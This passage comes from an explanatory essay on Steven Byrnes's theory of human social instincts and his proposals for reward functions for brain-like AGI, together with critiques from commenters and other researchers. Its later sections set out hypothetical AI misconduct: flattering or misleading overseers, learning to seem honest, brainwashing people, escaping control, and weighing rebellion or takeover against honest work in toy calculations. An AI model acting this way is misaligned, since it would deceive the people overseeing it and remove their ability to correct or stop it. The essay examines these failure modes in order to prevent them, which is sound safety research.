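The last step converts the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. Two more quantities matter here: whether the brain currently classes the person as a friend or an enemy, and how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes equates with a brief jump in bodily arousal. He presents the rule in diagrams, but a simplified version is:

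reward = friend or enemy × importance × apparent feeling

Suppose a friend counts as +1 and an enemy as −1. If a friend seems to be suffering (−0.8) in an encounter of importance 0.5, the reward is 1 × 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4, which is unpleasant. If the sufferer is an enemy, the same calculation gives +0.4. The real interaction would be more complicated, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can feel bad by itself.

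### Why a thought has to bring a real reward

In most RL systems, the reward function responds to events, and the value function does all the generalizing afterwards. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses the example of a spider to argue that this order would not produce lasting concern for anyone out of sight.

The genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that someone believes is behind the sofa. If a visible spider brings a reward of −1, an agent that hears about a hidden one might estimate its value at −0.8 because the situations are similar. The reward function detects nothing, so the actual reward is 0. Ignoring later rewards, the error is 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8. An agent that corrects half of each error will move its estimate to −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1. It soon learns that hidden spiders bring no penalty, and that it can avoid the penalty for visible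 ones by closing its eyes.

If a learned predictor feeds into the reward signal, the belief about the hidden spider triggers the predictor, which causes a real reward of −0.8. The agent expected −0.8, so the error is zero and the fear remains. Byrnes calls this upstream generalization, because the learning happens upstream of the reward signal. It depends on the restricted learning rate described above, since if the predictor kept learning from the empty room, its response would fade as the value function's would.

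The same calculation that applies to the spider also sustains concern for a friend in trouble in another city. It also explains how someone can feel pleasure that no outward event causes, as when they realize that a confusing remark made an hour ago was a compliment. This kind of reward is not behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, because it depends on what the agent is thinking.

### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

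Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four types by whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to like me and give me credit |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

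The right-hand column requires no additional mechanism. When Zoe makes eye contact with someone, turns to face them or says "hey", she triggers one of their innate detectors, so their circuit becomes sensitive to her feelings just when she is thinking about them. If the circuit often fires in such moments, that person learns to want Zoe to feel good about *them*, which is different from wanting her to feel good in general.

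This also suggests why compassion and the desire for admiration do not always go together. Byrnes imagines a woman named Phoebe who hardly reacts to a stranger's distant voice but reacts reliably to eye contact, so her circuit would mostly train her to seek approval. He speculates that many autistic people have the reverse pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

Sympathy Reward has some ugly consequences. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and Byrnes thinks people variously relieve that feeling by helping, by looking away, or by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than a person, or as actually doing fine. Even when sympathy does lead to help, the helper may override what the other person wants. Sympathy Reward alone would favour slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes credits Approval Reward with stopping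 most people from doing this.

### Plans to impress, and pride

Approval Reward can restrain sympathy in this way because it produces two kinds of desire. Consequentialist desires are about how the world ends up, while the other kind are about what happens along the way. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. The customer is wasting money if they care which pizza they end up with, but is getting just what they want if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

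Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow is a consequentialist desire. It leads to planning, and the best plan may involve a lie. Pride, by contrast, can bring an immediate reward. Someone whose friends admire baggy jeans can put on a pair and imagine the friends' reaction, and through upstream generalization the thought is faintly rewarding. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they look to others some 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He thinks this habit also supports long-term plans, because someone saving for a car gives up money now but can also feel proud now of being a person who saves.

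Byrnes thinks pride restrains ruthlessness because it applies to the steps of a plan as well as the result. An agent that cares only about outcomes will lie or seize power whenever doing so helps. An agent that is proud of its honesty finds the thought of lying unpleasant, so a plan that includes a lie is less appealing to it, however good the outcome. The agent has no reason to arrange the world to feel proud later, because the reward comes from what it is doing and thinking at the moment.

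Byrnes argues that a simpler mechanism would not have the same effect. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules. This is because the programmer can reward only what they see, while the human reward function has some access to a person's thoughts.

Byrnes concludes from introspection that he avoids lying out of pride, to protect his image of himself as honest, and not just from fear of getting caught. When tempted to say something dishonest, he does picture himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. But he feels this even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and he is quite willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. His experience may not be typical, since he calls himself more neurotic than most people.

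Pride also depends on whose approval one imagines. A commenter on the 2025 essay, who had been "pathologically selfless", described replacing the imagined judge with a fictional character of their own choosing. The commenter then felt proud of doing things for selfish benefit. If the account is accurate, imagined approval does restrain people, but a determined person can change whose approval they imagine.

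### The being that hates aliens

Byrnes tests his theory on a thought experiment about Omega, an all-powerful being that hates aliens. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that will save 100,000 humans from contracting HIV but also put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of one alien, so far away that no signal could ever pass between them. Nobody will ever know, and Byrnes presses it. The deal gets worse each day. By the tenth, the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and he refuses to press it.

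The laboratory AI described earlier also gets a series of increasingly antisocial options without punishment. Byrnes expects the AI to come to like them, so he needs to explain why a person does not.

In his first explanation, from August 2025, pressing the button would be unpleasant for him because he knows about the aliens, and thinking about their suffering triggers a displeasure as real as that of stubbing a toe. An AI with a behaviorist reward function incurs no such penalty unless someone catches it. He also explained how a human brain could care about these creatures, which might have no faces and communicate by gurgling, and so would never set off the innate detectors. He argued that the learned predictor picks up the idea of a suffering person from experience with humans, fires on the thought of a suffering alien, and does not unlearn this while no human is present. He concluded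 that this pause in learning helps keep people kind.

Byrnes withdrew this link between paused learning and kindness in July 2026. He wrote then that what matters in the aliens case is "pointing the reward function at the right thing", which here is the belief that the aliens are happy.

Byrnes had to make the correction because a paused predictor can preserve a fear of harmless spiders just as well as concern for a friend. The pause preserves whatever the predictor has learned, which amounts to kindness only if the predictor has learned to track somebody's welfare. The pause therefore still has a function in the circuit, but it is not the source of the kindness.

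Given Byrnes's own account of sympathy, the corrected explanation has a weakness. If a reward depends on a belief, a person can increase the reward by changing the belief. Someone who badly wanted the bubble tea might decide that gurgling creatures don't feel anything. Byrnes says people often reason this way about those they would rather not help. Also, refusing in an imaginary case doesn't show how someone would behave after years of such offers.

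### What the neuroscience supports

Byrnes acknowledges that the later steps are speculative. The two-part model is "rock-solid" in his own mind, and he is confident about the innate detectors and learned predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the brief simulation of other people's feelings, but calls his proposed circuit for compassion and spite "oversimplified at best". The full title of the paper's third version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026), still ends with "a sketch".

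Nobody has found the cells that Byrnes thinks signal when someone is thinking of a person. He guesses that they are a small group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, a region often involved in social behaviour. He expects two groups of cells that inhibit each other to signal friend and enemy, by analogy with the hypothalamic neurons for hunger and fullness. Researchers could look for the signal for thinking of a person by locating the brainstem's face detector and tracing where its output goes. Byrnes also hopes for a connectome, a complete wiring map, and thinks one for the mouse is possible within years.

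The mouse research on isolation and mating described earlier shows that small groups of hypothalamic cells can drive social behaviour. This supports the general picture, but it does not test the circuit Byrnes proposes for compassion, because he assigns loneliness and lust to other circuits.

Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that a rat in a T-shaped maze will choose the arm that helps another rat. Bartal and colleagues had reported in 2014 that rats free trapped rats, but only those they are friendly with, which fits a switch between friend and enemy. Byrnes points out a simpler explanation, that rats may make a particular squeak when happy and other rats may find the sound rewarding. He has found no evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate.

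Behavioural experiments on people may do little to test Byrnes's model. Under *Social drives 1*, a commenter worried that he was "adding more gears" to it with each new case, and suggested several tests. One would record brow and cheek muscles to see whether people can admire and condemn the same person at once. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. He acknowledged the risk of "post-hoc storytelling" and said he would put more trust in tracing neurons. This is a serious limitation, because a theory that can explain any everyday behaviour gets little support from such behaviour. For now, his many examples show that the circuit could explain human social life, but they provide little evidence that it does.

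The theory also assumes that the brain uses RL. Byrnes has argued about this with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, who dislikes the term because it implies that rewards are things in the environment and that the brain maximises a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for exponentially less. Byrnes answers that if someone published the brain's algorithm as software, everyone in AI would call it RL. He decided to say "the brain's Bellman-solving system" when talking to Sennesh, after the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to the values of those that follow.

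They largely agree on the first point. Byrnes says that cheese causes reward signals in a hungry mouse but is not itself a reward, and he cites Sennesh and Ramstead's *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (2025) in support. Their paper recasts goals and values in terms of "affective taxis" (in biology, taxis is movement towards or away from a stimulus). However, the broad definition of RL that Byrnes prefers supports fewer conclusions. Even decapitated cockroaches can learn to bend a leg to avoid a shock, but this doesn't imply that they have a reward for sympathy.

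The dopamine findings described earlier do not test Byrnes's circuit. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the classic account treats rewards as things the experimenter controls, such as a sip of liquid, but the brain's real reward function has many drives that interact in complicated ways, and its mathematical form is unknown.

### Do children learn norms through rewards?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also leaves open how a brain could come to reward itself for cultural or aesthetic values it has observed in mentors. One possible answer does not require an approval drive. Some philosophers think children learn what is shameful much as they learn vocabulary, because evolution gave them special biases for learning from others and emotional mechanisms for quickly taking up their culture's values.

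Byrnes agrees that culture supplies the content of norms, and he treats Approval Reward as the reason people adopt them. Approval Reward would explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, though they hear plenty from both. A bias towards copying prestigious people would produce that pattern, but learning by simple exposure would not obviously do so.

One reader pointed out that the desire for approval can explain why people join in when others already punish those who break norms, but not how the punishing began, especially for harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes. Byrnes suggested that it starts with ordinary conflict. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Alice gets angry because Beth is making her evening worse. Onlookers learn that anger reveals what a person values, so someone who wants to impress an admirer of honesty can get angry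 at liars. Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out how Beth comes to count as an enemy, and the reader called the model plausible pending that detail.

Language models can pick up norms by imitating people, without any approval drive. Byrnes would deny that human children learn norms in the same way. His best evidence is that sociopaths grow up in the same culture as other people and can often describe its norms well, but aren't moved by them. Byrnes suspects that sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which would shrink the importance term in the formula above, and with it all four social rewards, while leaving hunger at full strength. Their existence suggests that caring about a norm takes more than knowing it, although an inborn emotional mechanism for absorbing culture could fail in the same people.

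## Turning the theory into a reward function for a machine

By the end of 2025, Byrnes had a theory of human kindness and two rough plans for aligning a brain-like AGI. He compares the plans in his review of that year, *My AGI safety research* (2025). One plan is to set the AI's desires directly, so that it wants to obey people, follow the law or invent a better solar cell. The other is to give the AI something like human social instincts by changing the reward function from which its desires develop.

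He had serious doubts about both plans. He came to see them as two points on a spectrum and wrote, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks." Planting desires runs into the under-sculpting problem described earlier, since the AI never stops learning. He was also unnerved that such an AI would have a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. His main worry about the reward plan was that human instincts might work well only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives among people and has roughly as much power as they do.

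In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes called himself "much more pessimistic" about planting desires and worked only on the reward function. Humans are a precedent for this plan, and designers can draw on human experience when guessing how it will fail.

The document assumes that a laboratory has already built a brain-like AGI, and that its programmers have noticed it is ruthless and asked Byrnes what reward function to write. It also assumes that other groups will catch up within a year or two, perhaps within months, and that attempts to pause AI development have failed. Byrnes expects this scenario to end in human extinction, and says he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

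### What to copy from people

Byrnes would copy Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two drives directed at enemies. An easy way is to make the circuit's friend-or-enemy term always positive. In the earlier worked example, seeing an enemy suffer would then give a reward of −0.4 instead of +0.4.

Byrnes thinks sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning should be enough for an AI without spite to stand up to bullies. But the human circuit detects other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, and leaving out a major emotion might disrupt that process. He may therefore have to keep a little spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter suspected that the same processes produce both friendship and enmity, so that a capable system would resist any attempt to separate them.

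A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips to make them feel good. Approval Reward is meant to restrain that impulse, as it does in people.

Byrnes considered giving a ruthless AI a better goal instead, but he only knows how to install simple or concrete ones. For example, an AI that wants people to be pleased with its answers soon will tell them what sounds convincing, while one that wants them to be pleased eventually has a reason to take over and brainwash them.

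### The three ingredients

The reward code has to detect when the AI is thinking about joy or pain, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes weighs three ways to label the AI's concepts of emotion:

- **Copy the brain.** The AI has human-like emotions itself, and a learned predictor reads them as in the proposed human circuit.
- **Find the concepts afterwards.** The AI watches a great deal of video and forms concepts of emotion because they help it predict what people do. Programmers then search its network for those concepts and label them.
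- **Write the concepts by hand.** Byrnes thinks this hardly makes sense. Listing the emotions is easy, but each one has to connect to faces, sounds and situations, and the AI can get those connections only by learning.

He leans towards finding the concepts afterwards, although this approach faces the updating dilemma described earlier. All three approaches would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. Researchers might be able to build one from a complete wiring map of a human brain, with an enormous amount of interpretation.

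The AI must also apply these concepts to the people it meets or thinks about. It could understand grief and never consider whether the person in front of it is grieving. Byrnes sees no alternative here to copying the brain. Detectors for faces and voices would direct the AI's attention to a person's feelings, and a small extra reward would encourage it to pay attention to people. The detectors are the easiest part of the design, since ordinary machine learning can already recognise speech. The detectors in human brains also respond to charismatic animals, but Byrnes's gut feeling is that the AI should care specifically about people and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He adds that people mostly do want this "when it's costless", which gives animals little protection when treating them well requires people to give something up.

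Finally, thoughts about people's feelings must trigger rewards. Watching videos could develop the AI's sympathy but not its desire for approval, because nobody on the screen is thinking about the AI. To develop that desire, it needs live conversation, in which a person sets it a problem and says "great!" when it finds the answer. Programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts. Byrnes is clearly guessing about the conversations. His plans for 2026 had included pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) for reward functions and training environments, but the July document contains none.

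### How copied instincts could fail

An AI that sympathises with too few beings might care as little about people as people care about bacteria. If it sympathises with too many, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. In humans, innate detectors settle the clear cases, but culture and convenience affect the rest. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may read a blog post and start to care about them. Byrnes speculates that adults in the ancient Near East responded to realistic statues as if they were alive until around 1300–800 BC, which would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols. A commenter added that an AI's sympathy might fade with distance, so that it cared a lot about one nation and hardly at all about foreigners. Tuning the detectors carefully would help at first, but it would not stop the AI from later reasoning its way to caring about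 a different set of beings.

Byrnes uses a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist to debate the effect of great power. The pessimist thinks people behave well largely because they might get caught, so nothing would restrain a superintelligence that could devise undetectable lies. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

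The optimist answers that pride does not depend on a real audience. Some people try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist replies that people do think and behave worse when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed sane and humble. The optimist also hopes that engineers could adjust whatever makes humans need regular contact with others.

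Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly. The example of Lee supports this only weakly because, as the optimist admits, Lee's power was never absolute.

Goals about outcomes might also weaken the other motives. An AI that wanted both to maximize pleasure and to respect social norms could slowly change the norms until they permitted maximum pleasure. The optimist thinks an AI that valued its own good conduct would notice what it was doing and object. A single superintelligence could also plan ahead to avoid the kind of drift that happens in human culture because nobody is in charge of it.

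*Reward Function Design* reprints an older proposal by Byrnes that shows how the two kinds of motive could combine. An AI scores each plan on whether it leads to many paperclips and on whether humans remain in control throughout, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight. A takeover that scores 1 for paperclips and 0.1 for control averages 0.55, so it loses to a modest plan that scores 0.6 for paperclips and 0.9 for control, which averages 0.75. But if the paperclip score has no upper limit and the takeover earns 10, its average rises to 5.05 and it wins. The pessimist's fear is therefore reasonable wherever only one of the two motives can grow without limit.

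The optimist's best reply is that Sympathy Reward would override every other motive if it were extremely strong and do nothing if it were extremely weak, so some strength in between should have an effect without taking over. The pessimist partly accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right setting. A setting that works at one level of ability might also fail at the next, when the AI can imagine better outcomes and more ways to reach them. Byrnes now thinks this problem is a practical danger, not an impossibility.

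### An AI that takes pride in the truth

Even if pride is stable, the designers have to control what the AI is proud of. Byrnes describes two ways a man named Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, the people Bob admires love wine, and he wants to be someone they would admire. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste, comes to admire people who share his enthusiasm, and so feels proud of being like them. Byrnes suspects that "internal cross-talk" between thoughts also contributes. He used to attribute this effect to a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. A smart AI would correct such a mistake, so he hopes the effect doesn't depend on it.

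The person-first route would be easy to set up, since programmers can choose whose approval the AI wants. Suppose they choose someone named Hugh. Hugh will sometimes approve of honesty and sometimes of a flattering answer or a well-hidden mistake. He expresses approval in all these cases, so the AI learns to seek that. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to seem honest first, so stopping the training early would not help.

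He therefore prefers to start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These drives do little for safety by themselves, since any agent with goals benefits from being less confused. But Byrnes thinks that in social settings they can develop into pride in being honest and clear, and he believes this happened to him. The AI, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", would have read-only access to every book and website. It would think about how to protect the world from a rogue superintelligence and tell people its conclusions, even when they disliked them.

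He judges each possible target by whether programmers could install it, whether people would agree to use it, and whether it could protect the world within months. Some alternatives fail badly. He knows of no single engineering problem whose solution would provide that protection. An AI that acted on its own might well succeed, but it would escape human control and decide the whole future by its own idea of goodness. An obedient assistant would probably end up flattering people.

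The truth-seeking AI does well on public acceptance because many people like the idea of an AI with human-like social instincts. Its weakness is that people may not believe it. The AI must also care enough about the future to work on what matters, but not so much that it escapes and takes charge. Byrnes hopes for such a balance because some humans seem to have one.

Byrnes says of his own plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he thinks the other plans are worse. He admits he is proposing to copy part of his own temperament, and his pessimist calls the route from confusion to honesty a "Rube Goldberg plan", after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines. The evidence that the route works in people comes mostly from his introspection. The design also still requires the AI to want real people's approval, so some of the incentive to flatter remains. Byrnes next wants to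 study how differences in innate drives produce different adult personalities. One reader warned that research linking personality to genes and the brain is so sparse that he might be starting from scratch.

### Other designs

Inverse RL, the method of inferring a reward function from behaviour, has a cooperative version in which a person and a machine work towards a reward that only the person knows. Asked how his work related to this, Byrnes gave five doubts, with the caveat that he wasn't fully confident:

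1. The machine has to identify which of its learned patterns, if any, correspond to a human or to human values.
2. It might change the person whose wishes it is supposed to infer, so that the wishes become easier to satisfy.
3. It defers to the person only while it has something to learn. Once it thinks it has learned everything, it may ignore a correction even if it is wrong.
4. The method may not work with brain-like AGI, and algorithms that do allow it may be much less powerful.
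5. Wanting whatever a particular person wants at the moment may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The first doubt applies equally to Byrnes's own design, whose first component is a set of labelled concepts that nobody yet knows how to produce.

A commenter on *Reward Function Design* made a related suggestion, which was to treat the reward as evidence about what is valuable. The agent would receive r = θ + ε, where r is the observed reward, θ is the true value and ε is random error. Since its goal is to increase θ, it would gain nothing by tampering with r, which would only make its evidence worse. When Byrnes asked for an algorithm that works this way, the commenter knew of no established one that fits well, but thought some existing methods could be adapted.

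Rubi Hudson has proposed modifying an AI's goals mathematically. One transformation is meant to let people shut the AI down without making it less useful, and another removes its incentive to fool whoever is monitoring it. According to a commenter who recommended the work, the shutdown proposal assumes that the AI judges actions by their consequences and actually tries to maximise its reward. Byrnes objected that this is a design for a motivation and not yet for a reward function. A programmer needs code that runs, and the mathematics tends to leave out which learned patterns stand for a person or an off switch. If someone could write the desired motivation perfectly as code, he asked, why not put it straight into the planner and delete the RL? He conceded that he should read Hudson's posts more carefully. His objection is fair, but it also applies to "pride in honesty", which describes a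 motivation and has not yet been written as code.

Another commenter suggested searching for good reward functions by computer, using simulated worlds with many agents. Byrnes answered that theory has to come first, and trial and error can then set the details. One such detail is the strength of each drive, which matters because people with extremely strong or weak drives tend to have serious psychological problems. But success in a simulation might be misleading, because agents that grew up among other AIs could learn compassion for AIs and remain indifferent to humans.

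### Making the AI cautious

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed making AIs averse to risk, so that they prefer a modest payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Their idea has the simplest formula of any of these designs:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth, u is how much it values that wealth, and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. As w grows, u approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so even owning the universe is worth at most 1. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $500 is worth 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993. If a failed rebellion would leave the AI with nothing, it prefers a certain $500 to any rebellion with less than a 99.3 percent chance of success. Existing wealth scales down the value of all further gains by the same factor, so a rich AI makes the same choice.

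A commenter under the July document argued that this makes it unnecessary to know what the AI ultimately wants. The commenter cited an example in which the payment needed for good alignment work fell from 2 percent of the universe to $1.99. Byrnes asked what would happen if people could not check the work. In his toy case, the AI has to advise a company on stopping a rogue superintelligence that someone else may soon build:

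| Option | What the AI gets |
|---|---|
| Rebel | 50%: it rules the universe. 50%: it gets nothing, and the rogue later crushes it. |
| Give flattering advice | It gets $500 for certain, but the advice fails and the rogue later crushes it. |
| Give honest advice | X%: people accept the advice, and it gets $500 and survives. Otherwise it gets nothing, and the rogue later crushes it. |

Rebelling and giving honest advice have the same worst outcome, but a successful rebellion brings a better reward. Honest advice is therefore the AI's better choice only if it succeeds more than 50 percent of the time. Byrnes doubts that it would, because people may reject an unwelcome plan. Making the AI more cautious does not solve this, since an AI that badly wants the certain $500 will also be drawn to flattery. Paying only after the advice has proved good does not solve it either, because if the advice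 proves bad, nobody will be left to withhold the money.

The commenter said Byrnes had found a real flaw but thought it could be overcome. By that stage, people would let the AI carry out its plans without approving them, so honest work would succeed almost 100 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for rebellion. Byrnes replied that an AI with that much freedom can leave, and that offers of payment mean little to an AI that can take what it wants. The commenter answered that the AI's wealth doesn't affect its choices and proposed giving it control of the account that pays it. The formula supports the point about wealth but doesn't show why an AI that already holds the money would still do the work.

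### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks designers can accept motives much stranger than any Byrnes would copy. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that alien motives would be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could, but that nobody needs to build one. He thinks designers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which mainly requires it to refuse opportunities to go rogue. Its reasons could be ones no human would recognise, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would. Carlsmith wrote the essay before he joined Anthropic and, in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), says that he speaks only for himself.

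Carlsmith and Byrnes agree that safety depends on motives that apply to actions as well as results. Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, which is one of Byrnes's reasons for using a human template. He admits that his argument does not rule out an AI finding a harmful plan that its scruples permit, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in smarter-than-human AI. Much of his optimism comes from how well current systems behave, but Byrnes does not think that evidence applies to brain-like AGI.

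Byrnes published his next annual review, *My AGI safety research* (2026), on 4 December 2026. He kept the previous year's account of the threat with minor updates, and still holds that the brain's learning algorithm is more powerful than LLMs. One epigraph adapts a joke from the sitcom *The Good Place*, in which a character hopes to be given a mythical animal. Here the animal is a "robustly positive AI x-risk intervention", something that would reliably reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.
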